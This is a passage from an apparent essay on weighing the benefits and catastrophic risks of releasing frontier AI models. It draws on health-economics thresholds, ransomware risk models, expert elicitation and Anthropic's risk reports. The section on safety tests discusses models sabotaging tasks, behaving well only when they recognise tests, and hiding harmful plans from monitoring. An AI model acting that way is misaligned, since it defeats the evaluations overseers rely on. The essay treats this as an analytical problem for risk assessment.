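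Net benefit avoids the faults of the ratio but still depends on the comparator, and a laboratory has more comparators to choose from than a health service does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

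A company can use more than one of these baselines. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons partly by what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, but it compares itself with current rivals when it assesses marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which kind of baseline they used. The difference grows over time, because each generation of models adds to H when the baseline is the AI of 2023, while H can return to nearly zero whenever a rival releases a new model if the baseline is the most dangerous model already available.

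In a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, two laboratories each have a model whose release would bring a benefit of 0.3. Total harm is 1.0 if only one laboratory releases its model and 1.1 if both do, because an attacker could do most of the same things with one model as with two. Benefit and harm are in the same unit, so v is 1. The table shows the net benefit to everyone, not to the companies.

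| | Second laboratory holds | Second laboratory releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First laboratory holds** | 0 | −0.7 |
| **First laboratory releases** | −0.7 | −0.5 |

If the first laboratory assumes that the second will release, its own release adds 0.3 of benefit and 0.1 of harm, a gain of 0.2, so it releases. The second laboratory reasons the same way. Both calculations are correct, but together the two releases cause a loss of 0.5, whereas there would have been no loss if neither laboratory had released.

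This can happen even though both laboratories are trying to maximise the same total, because each acts on what it expects the other to do. If the first laboratory thinks there is a probability p that the second will release, its own release changes the total by 0.2p − 0.7(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 7/9, or about 78%, so below that it should hold. A widespread belief that everyone else is about to release can therefore lead laboratories to release, making the belief true.

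### Counting only marginal risk

The argument for counting only marginal risk is that a decision should be judged only by what it changes. If the second laboratory has already released its model and can't take it back, most of the harm will happen whatever the first one does. By withholding its model, the first laboratory would deprive people of 0.3 of benefit to prevent 0.1 of harm. NICE reasons similarly when it accepts a poor-value treatment as the comparator because doctors will go on using it.

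Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, because the true outcomes of either are often delayed, costly to establish or unknowable. This is especially true of catastrophes because they are rare. A rule that ignored existing tools would treat a model as dangerous for giving advice that anyone can find with a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025).

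Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but object to using competitors' models as the baseline, partly for practical reasons. A company would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models. It would also have to show that adding another dangerous model makes little difference, which often isn't true. Attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find it awkward to switch. They may also be able to combine two models with different strengths. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the second roughly doubles the risk.

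Overlap between models, where it exists, also reduces the benefit of another release. If a rival's model already gives attackers nearly everything the new one would, it probably does the same for doctors and programmers. In the two-laboratory example, the second release brings the full 0.3 of benefit but only 0.1 of extra harm. If overlap cut that benefit to 0.05, the net benefit would be −0.05 and the laboratory should not release the model. A company that lowers H because rival models are similar has to account for that similarity when it estimates B.

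A harder problem is that the laboratories' separate calculations can leave out most of the harm even when all the estimates are right. In the example, each laboratory attributes 0.1 of harm to itself, although the total is 1.1, so neither counts the remaining 0.9. A reader's comment on the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* contains a starker case, though the reader meant it as a correction. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. Each developer, taking the other two as given, would therefore find that it added 2.88 percentage points, and the three contributions would sum to only 8.64 of the 89.28 points.

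Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions still hold every operator liable.

The blog post also objects that a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. This is a serious objection to a fixed limit but much less of one to a net-benefit rule, because a smaller step brings less benefit as well as less harm. If a laboratory compares each step with the one before, the net benefits of the steps add up to the net benefit of the whole. The same is true of several laboratories that release one after another. In the two-laboratory example, the first laboratory to decide would face a net benefit of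 −0.7 and would not release, and the second would then face the same figure.

The sequence fails if the first laboratory doesn't apply the rule. Its release then becomes part of everyone else's comparator, and the least careful company sets the standard. This is the race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues fear. OpenAI promises that if it weakens its safeguards in response to a rival, it will keep them more protective than the rival's. That limits how far one company can lower its safeguards at a time, but a standard set just above the least careful company's will fall whenever that company lowers its own.

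Rivals may also react to a release, in which case the comparator isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic, which he runs, pushes other companies towards safer practices, partly because they lose recruits to it when they lag behind. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Both effects belong in H, with opposite signs. Existing hospital care doesn't react in a comparable way.

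The most defensible comparator depends on what the rival has done. If it has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, and the marginal calculation is right for the next release. Even so, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that a comparison made on the day of release doesn't establish how much harm an open model could cause later. If the rival offers its model only through an app, it could still withdraw the model or strengthen the safeguards, so a laboratory shouldn't treat the harm as inevitable. If the rival has only announced a release, the laboratory should estimate how likely that release is and account for how its own decision would affect that likelihood.

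In all these cases the laboratory should publish the joint figure beside its own. In the example, one company can use the marginal figure of +0.2 to decide what to do once the other has released. The joint figure of −0.5 is useful to a government because it shows that an agreement by both to hold would be worth 0.5.

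## Estimating benefit and expected harm

Even with a comparator settled, a laboratory needs numbers for B and H to use the rule B − vH > 0. Economists can estimate the benefit of AI by asking users what it is worth to them. Expected harm is much harder to estimate because the worst events have never happened. Researchers have to estimate each step that would lead to such an event and then combine the estimates.

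### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of what they gain. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated it with an online choice experiment. In March 2026, the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random.

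The share of people who refuse $50 to give up AI for a month is an estimate of the share who value that month at more than $50, and the shares at all seven amounts trace out a demand curve. The median on this curve is $11.40, the payment at which half of users would give up AI for a month. The mean, which is the area under the curve, is $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year for the United States.

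| Figure used | Value per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Median | $11.40 | $15.8 billion |

The mean is eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. A net-benefit rule should in principle use the mean, since total benefit is the mean benefit times the number of people. The median describes a typical user and doesn't reflect how much those who value AI most would lose.

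The mean, however, is sensitive to the cap on valuations. The researchers set the cap at $500, and 12% of respondents refused even that amount. If the same 12% would also refuse $600, raising the cap to $600 would add $12 a month to the mean. This would raise the total by about $17 billion a year, which is more than the entire total based on the median.

The experiment measures willingness to accept, the least that people would take to give something up. This is usually higher than willingness to pay, the most they would pay to get it, partly because people's incomes limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose willingness to accept because their respondents already had AI, and it suits a question about taking AI away. But a laboratory deciding whether to release a model is offering people something new. Willingness to pay for the improvement would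 fit that decision better, and would probably give a smaller estimate of the benefit.

### From all AI tools to one more model

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about losing every AI tool at once. If only one company's model disappeared, most of its users would presumably switch to another. The survey found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. The researchers think this may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user. A new model therefore adds only a fraction of the $172 billion, and the survey can't show how large a fraction.

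A laboratory also cannot assume that better models steadily raise the value of AI to each user. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, in an updated estimate, puts the total value to American users at $183 billion in July 2026. All the growth in that total since March came from additional users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

A laboratory could measure the benefit of a particular model more directly with a randomised experiment. It could give the model to randomly chosen customers for a month, then ask what they would pay to keep it instead of going back to the old one. However, some people would be using the model before the laboratory had decided that it was safe.

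The total also covers only Americans aged 18 to 64. It excludes the profits of AI companies and of the firms that use their products, as well as any effect on the pace of scientific discovery. Respondents may have forgotten about AI built into other services, such as search engines. The total also omits harms such as compulsive use and the loss of skills that people stop practising. These gaps may matter little for a model that is mainly good at conversation, but the survey could miss nearly all the benefit of one that is unusually good at designing drugs.

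### Building up expected harm

For harm, the usual approach is a risk model, which breaks a bad outcome into steps and estimates each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of these for cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. (Other researchers cite this work as Barrett et al., after another of its authors.) Each model has the same form:

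expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The first step is to define the threat. One of the nine models concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in software exposed to the internet, steal the data and then lock it.

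Nobody has a list of attackers, so the next step is to estimate how many there are. Murray and colleagues began with roughly 700 criminal affiliates, who use ransomware that others develop, and assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups target companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the rest break in this way. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The best guess is therefore 2,000 attempts a year, but multiplying the two low figures gives 75 and multiplying the two high ones gives 20,000.

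To succeed, an attacker has to complete every stage of the attack, such as getting in, avoiding detection and moving through the network. The probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier stages worked, so small improvements compound. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 60% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, it succeeds about 17% of the time.

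The table continues the example. The 10 groups and 200 attempts come from the ransomware model, and the other figures are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 8% | 17% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $80 million | $306 million |

The loss nearly quadruples, although AI made no single stage of the attack more than slightly easier. The $226 million increase is measured against a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, so it isn't the H of any particular release. If models already available to attackers had raised the yearly loss to $290 million, a new model would add only $16 million.

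The nine models also assume that attackers can get round all of a laboratory's safeguards, and they leave out any improvement in defences. Both choices tend to exaggerate the harm. A laboratory could correct for the first by multiplying the estimate by the probability that attackers get round the safeguards. Correcting for the second is more complicated, because the effect on defences depends on who gets the AI model first.

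*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a race between attackers and defenders who use the same AI. Defenders have more to do, because they have to test a repair and wait for users to install it, while attackers only need a working exploit. In this model, giving both sides a better AI at the same time doesn't help the defenders and can leave them worse off, but giving it to the defenders first does help. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. H therefore depends on how the laboratory releases a model, and each release option needs its own estimate of H.

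Multiplying factors in this way fails for the disasters that matter most. If amateurs never attack nuclear facilities today, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. The analyst then has to guess how many attackers will appear, without a baseline. The same applies to a pathogen that nobody has yet been able to make.

### From test scores to probabilities

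Laboratories know how well an AI model scores on tests, but a risk model requires an estimate of how much the AI model would help a criminal. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that a formula linking the two would be ideal, but nobody has one. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate that help from the test scores.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one stage of an attack on a large American company: creating and installing malicious software. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of doing this without AI. They then showed the experts five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours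 to solve the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Participants had 15 minutes per exercise, and some felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty nudged them towards higher answers as they went on.

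More worryingly, the two groups of experts reached different conclusions from the same test results. On the fourth exercise, the final estimates in one group were between 55% and 60%, while both people who answered in the other group said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that had it. The second thought that neat puzzles reveal little about real attacks, in which many problems are tangled together. If the rest of the risk model stays the same, using the first group's estimates instead of the second's nearly doubles the expected harm.

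For the later ransomware model, Murray and colleagues gave nine experts much more time. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, gave a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and revised them after a discussion. This took too long to repeat for the other eight models, so the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They then drew values at random from the estimates many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

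The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70% lower. When all the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

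According to the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven scenarios and lowered them in two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The decreases may not be real, because they arose partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those used for a world without AI, which removed some of the largest losses from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They also warn that a few enormous losses may account for much of the average damage, and that experts find such extremes hard to judge. This is a serious problem for a net-benefit rule because H is an average.

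*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a January white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends using Bayesian networks to combine different sorts of evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. The analyst specifies how likely each quantity is to take each value, given the values of the quantities that point to it. When there is new evidence about one quantity, a computer updates the probabilities for the others.

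Here is a very small network, with invented numbers. A laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can give expert-level help with an attack. Such help would raise the attack's chance of success from 2% to 5%, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.9%. The model then passes a difficult hacking test, which 90% of models with expert-level ability would pass but only 20% of others. The probability that it has the ability rises to

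(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

and the attack's chance of success rises to about 4%. A capability threshold would have turned the test into a yes or a no. The network instead turns it into a change in expected harm, which is what a net-benefit rule needs.

The numbers needed for these estimates are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies may overstate threats to sell protection. They suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. One such incident occurred in 2025, when a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. This kind of check is good for common crimes, but it can't be done for AI catastrophes because there have been none.

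### A conclusion that rested on sixteen people

Anthropic also relied on the opinions of a small group when it concluded in its February Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored so close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of how well it could work by itself that they could no longer measure the limits of its ability. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

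The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Other things being equal, the second estimate implies 49 times the expected harm.

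Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and in its original review METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

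METR also objected that the introduction told staff Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a dangerous level of ability in or out, and that the heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR's own randomised trials with programmers had also shown that people are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. Finally, METR argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose what to study.

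METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic can't have had the evidence from those months when it decided to release the model.

### Why safety tests are weaker than clinical trials

In a randomised trial, investigators assign treatment by chance. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. The Canadian defibrillator trial's survival estimate was imprecise, but more patients would have made it more precise. Consulting more experts, however, doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

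AI researchers can run similar trials for some of the steps in a risk model. Murray and colleagues would prefer such studies to expert estimates, but say they are expensive and sometimes impossible. Researchers cannot, for example, recruit a government's best hackers for a realistic experiment, or run a trial of the final step, in which a capable attacker causes a catastrophe.

Clinical trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. The same arithmetic applies to tests of a model's behaviour. If a model has 3,000 opportunities to sabotage its work during testing and never does, it might still do so once in every 1,000 similar tasks, or 1,000 times in every million after release.

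This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Drug trials have a related problem, because patients may feel better just because they know they are being treated. Investigators deal with it by giving some patients a dummy pill and not telling anyone who has which. Evaluators have no equally reliable way to hide a test from a model. If the model behaved well in 2,700 of the 3,000 tests because it recognised them, only the other 300 would be informative, and the rate of sabotage in real use could be as high as 1 in 100.

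Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that its tests were robust to this problem, and that its models were unlikely to be able to plan or carry out harmful actions without its monitoring picking up some sign of them. Several of its other arguments depend on these claims, because they treat the lack of observed severe misbehaviour as evidence that such misbehaviour was unlikely. If the models were better at hiding than Anthropic thought, several of its low estimates would be wrong together. Multiplying them as though their errors were independent would make the combined estimate look far more certain than it was.

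### An invented release

Suppose a laboratory has finished a frontier model and is using evidence like this to decide whether to release it now or in three months. The example is invented, and only the $172 billion figure comes from a study.

The laboratory expects the model to add 5% to the value that Americans get from AI, or $8.6 billion a year. Releasing it now instead of in three months brings a quarter of that:

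B = $172 billion × 0.05 × 3/12 = $2.15 billion

The example uses the mean. If the laboratory had started from the median, B would be only about $200 million. The example also counts only American users' gains, but a real calculation should include people elsewhere, since a catastrophe could harm them too.

The possible harm is that an early release leads to a catastrophe that would not have happened under a hold. The unit of harm is one catastrophe, provisionally valued at v = $1 trillion, and H is the probability of catastrophe that the early release adds. The laboratory isn't sure what that probability is, so it considers three possible values and weights each by how plausible it seems.

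| Added probability of catastrophe over the three months | Weight | What might make it true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6 | Existing models already give attackers almost the same help |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | The model gives attackers more help, but safeguards stop most of them |
| 3% | 0.1 | The tests have missed a dangerous ability or tendency |

The weights could come from ten experts whom the laboratory trusts equally, six of whom chose the lowest probability, three the middle one and one the highest. Murray and colleagues combine their experts' estimates in much the same way, by giving each expert an equal chance of supplying the numbers for a run of the simulation.

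The 3% possibility is the least likely but contributes most of the expected harm (the calculation is in a later section). It is also the hardest to rule out by running more of the same tests, because it is the case in which those tests don't work.

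## Choosing the threshold

The harm value in the invented release was $1 trillion per catastrophe, and nothing so far supports that figure over one ten times larger or smaller. Health economists have debated for decades how to set such an exchange rate. They have based λ on the health that new spending displaces, on what people would pay for better health, and on political decisions. In Britain the resulting figures for one QALY differ by a factor of more than four, and not all of the reasoning behind them applies to AI.

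### What new spending displaces

NICE can't enlarge the NHS budget, so funding one treatment leaves less money for other patients' care. The health those patients lose is the treatment's opportunity cost. One basis for λ is therefore the cost of producing one more QALY elsewhere in the NHS.

The opportunity cost is hard to observe. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, by Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, points out that NICE does not decide what local services will cut and cannot identify the likely cuts. Rationing often means longer waits and reduced services rather than the closure of a clinic, so researchers have to infer the loss from statistics.

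Claxton, Martin, Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence...*, did this with data from the 152 primary care trusts, the local bodies that then bought care for the NHS in England. They divided spending into 23 disease areas and estimated how a change in total spending altered the amount spent on each area, and how that amount altered deaths from those diseases. Places with sicker people tend to get more money, which can make spending look useless, so the researchers used a statistical technique meant to isolate the effect of spending.

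The researchers could detect an effect on deaths in only 11 of the 23 areas. According to the University of York, where the team was based, the rest of the calculation relied on three assumptions: that a year's spending affects health only in that year, that it reduces illness in the same proportion as deaths, and that the 12 unmeasured areas respond like the measured ones. The result was £12,936 per QALY, at 2008 levels of spending. Counting only the life-years saved in the 11 areas, adjusted for quality, would have given £28,045, so more than half of the health in the estimate comes from the assumptions.

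The invented treatment in the first section cost an extra £12,000 and gained 0.4 of a QALY. At £12,936 per QALY, funding it displaces 12,000 / 12,936, or about 0.93 of a QALY, so the net loss is 0.53 of a QALY per patient treated. At NICE's lower threshold of £25,000, the net loss was only 0.08.

In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (Office of Health Economics), Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex accepted that the threshold should equal the cost of the displaced QALY but thought the estimate was too low. Claxton and colleagues had used differences between trusts at one moment to predict what would happen inside a single trust if its budget changed. That doesn't work if trusts make decisions in systematically different ways. Barnsley and colleagues also objected to the assumption that patients whose lives are saved go on to live as long as healthy people of the same age, and in better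 health than the average patient with their disease. If these patients live shorter or less healthy lives than assumed, each QALY costs the NHS more.

Claxton and colleagues thought any error was in the other direction, because trusts appeared to lose more health per pound when they were short of money and making cuts, which is the situation an expensive new drug creates. The York researchers replied to the critique and later asked experts to put probabilities on the disputed assumptions. OHE economists responded that this exercise mainly showed how uncertain such estimates are. Soares, Sculpher and Claxton (2021) replied to that comment.

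The dispute may not change the decision about the invented treatment, which fails at any threshold below £30,000. Claxton and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the true threshold is below that figure. This probability doesn't account for doubts about their assumptions, but their estimate of the threshold would have to more than double to change the decision.

### What people would pay for health

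Another way to set λ is to estimate how much other spending people would give up for better health. Lomas and colleagues report that British government guidance values a QALY at £60,000 on this basis, while the health department puts the cost of producing one in the NHS at £15,000. At £60,000, the invented treatment has a net monetary benefit of £24,000 − £12,000 = +£12,000.

Both figures can be right. If people value a QALY at £60,000 and the NHS can produce one for £15,000, the government has a good reason to give the NHS more money. But until it does, each time the NHS spends £12,000 on a treatment that gains 0.4 of a QALY, it displaces 0.8 of a QALY elsewhere, which is a net loss of health however highly people value a QALY.

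The estimates also vary enormously. Lomas and colleagues cite a review of 42 American studies that produced values from $40,000 to $675,000 per QALY.

### A threshold set by ministers

NICE used neither method to set its old range of £20,000 to £30,000. According to Lomas and colleagues, the range originally reflected NICE's past decisions, and NICE didn't revise it when evidence on displaced health appeared. In December 2025, as part of a trade agreement with the United States, the government announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in April 2026. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70, and its chief executive said the new thresholds were meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy.

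In the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), ministers argue that NICE's threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, a public policy question that elected politicians should decide. They gave themselves the power to direct NICE on the threshold, although 40% of the written comments on one consultation question raised concerns about political interference. The government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes to medicines access* (2026) makes the economic case that British drug exports worth at least £5 billion a year can enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years, and that companies have a stronger incentive to launch new drugs in Britain. NICE had already recommended two cancer drugs under the new threshold.

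Critics think the health service is paying for an industrial policy. In a July 2026 BMJ analysis, *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill estimate that the agreement will cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. Their estimate covers the whole agreement, including the government's promise to double the share of national income it spends on new medicines, and not only the change in the threshold. The BMJ Group (2026) adds that the money will come out of other care unless the government provides more.

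*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) objects that the calculation gives no value to the health gains from the new medicines or to tariff-free trade. The paper applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors (doctors still in training) and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, a result it presents as absurd.

The objection about missing benefits is correct, because the 229,000 figure covers only one side of a net-benefit calculation. But the health benefits could be modest if the NHS gets only a few extra medicines a year and otherwise pays more for drugs it would have bought anyway. The comparison with doctors' pay is a weaker objection, because unfunded pay rises may well displace care too, and the total sounds absurd mainly because people rarely calculate it. In *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers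 say*, Marshall (2026) reports an early estimate from the drug industry's trade body, but that estimate also covers only one side.

The government could help settle the matter by publishing its own impact assessment, but it has refused. The pharmaphorum article *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* reports that in September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate. Ministers may legitimately give up some health for trade, but a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 doesn't show how much they gave up, or for what. Before the change, Lomas and colleagues had argued that if NICE's range reflected anything besides displaced health, someone should state what it was and how much it counted.

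### No fixed budget for harm

A laboratory that releases a model doesn't draw on anything like the NHS budget. It uses computing power that it could have used for something else, but the company bears that cost. The harm falls on other people and doesn't displace any existing programme. Researchers therefore can't estimate v the way Claxton and colleagues estimated λ, however much data they collect.

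A government could create such a budget by capping the total expected harm from all releases. Suppose the cap is 10 units, and three models would each use 5 units and bring benefits of $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. The government would approve the first two, which bring $10 billion and $6 billion per unit of harm. The rejected model would bring $4 billion per unit, so any v between $4 billion and $6 billion would lead to the same decisions. This works much like a market in pollution permits. But someone would still have to make a value judgement when choosing the cap. A cap of 15 units, for example, would let in the third model and lower v.

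### The value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is easier to apply to AI, because people can place a value on safety without having a fixed budget for it. Governments already value safety this way when they use the value of a statistical life. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

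The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per life, up from $9.1 million for 2012. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million. At $14.2 million per life, the $1 trillion in the invented release corresponds to about 70,000 deaths if there is no other damage. A catastrophe that killed a million people would need a v of at least $14.2 trillion.

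These values probably cannot be scaled up in this way. At $14.2 million per life, a person would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. They would then pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, which is more than most people have. Many people would also refuse to bear that risk for any sum. Lomas and colleagues cite the economist Mishan's point that no compensation is possible once it is known who will die. No single value of a life therefore holds for risks of every size.

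This objection is weaker when a release adds only a tiny probability of catastrophe, because each person's own risk is also tiny. If a release added a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, each person would bear a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is well within the range that economists study. At $14.20 each, 8 billion people would pay about $114 billion to avoid it. That implies a v of $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. The fact that no one could pay that amount doesn't matter, because v is only multiplied by small probabilities.

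Correlated deaths pose a more serious problem. In a town of 100,000 people, each person might independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, or there might be a 1 in 100,000 chance that everybody dies together. In both cases, each resident faces the same risk and would presumably pay the same amount to reduce it, and the expected number of deaths is one. But the second risk also threatens the town itself and everyone who could mourn or rebuild it. A value derived from what people pay for their own safety leaves out both this loss and people who haven't been born.

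The calculation also assumed that everyone in the world would pay as much as an American. People in poor countries would pay much less because they have less money. Basing v on what they would actually pay would put a lower value on their lives, which is hard to defend when they have no say in the release.

### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the value of life to work out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as society uses it, but each year of use brings a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. In the model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption forever.

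If c is consumption per person and u(c) is the well-being it brings, with death counted as zero, society should choose T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first part is the probability of surviving, which falls as T rises. The second part is the well-being of the survivors, which rises with T. One more year of AI adds g to consumption, as a proportion, and costs a probability δ of losing everything. To compare them, Jones needs the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. He calls this v(c), but L(c) avoids confusion with the harm value:

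L(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as δL(c) is less than g, and should stop at the level of consumption c* where

L(c*) = g / δ

The size of the population and the weight given to future years drop out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so L, the ratio of the two, is about 6 today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction per year, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore use AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

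With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, L(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c = 4, at about 55 times today's consumption. With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. L(c) is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, at about 1.57 times today's consumption.

| Curvature of utility | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
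|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |

With logarithmic utility, society should thus accept a one in three chance of extinction for a two in three chance of enormous wealth. With γ = 2, it should accept a 4% chance of extinction. Setting γ = 2 doesn't by itself justify much caution, but it does limit the acceptable risk even if AI would make consumption infinite. Infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to 7, so society should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get it, if people would otherwise live as they do now forever. In a second model, Jones allows for 2% annual growth without AI, which makes the alternative more attractive and halves the limit to about 7%.

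### Objections to Jones's model

Jones doesn't intend his figures as a policy and says that his values for δ are "completely made up", but the result depends heavily on them. With logarithmic utility, society should use the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%, because g/δ then falls to 5, below today's L of 6. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

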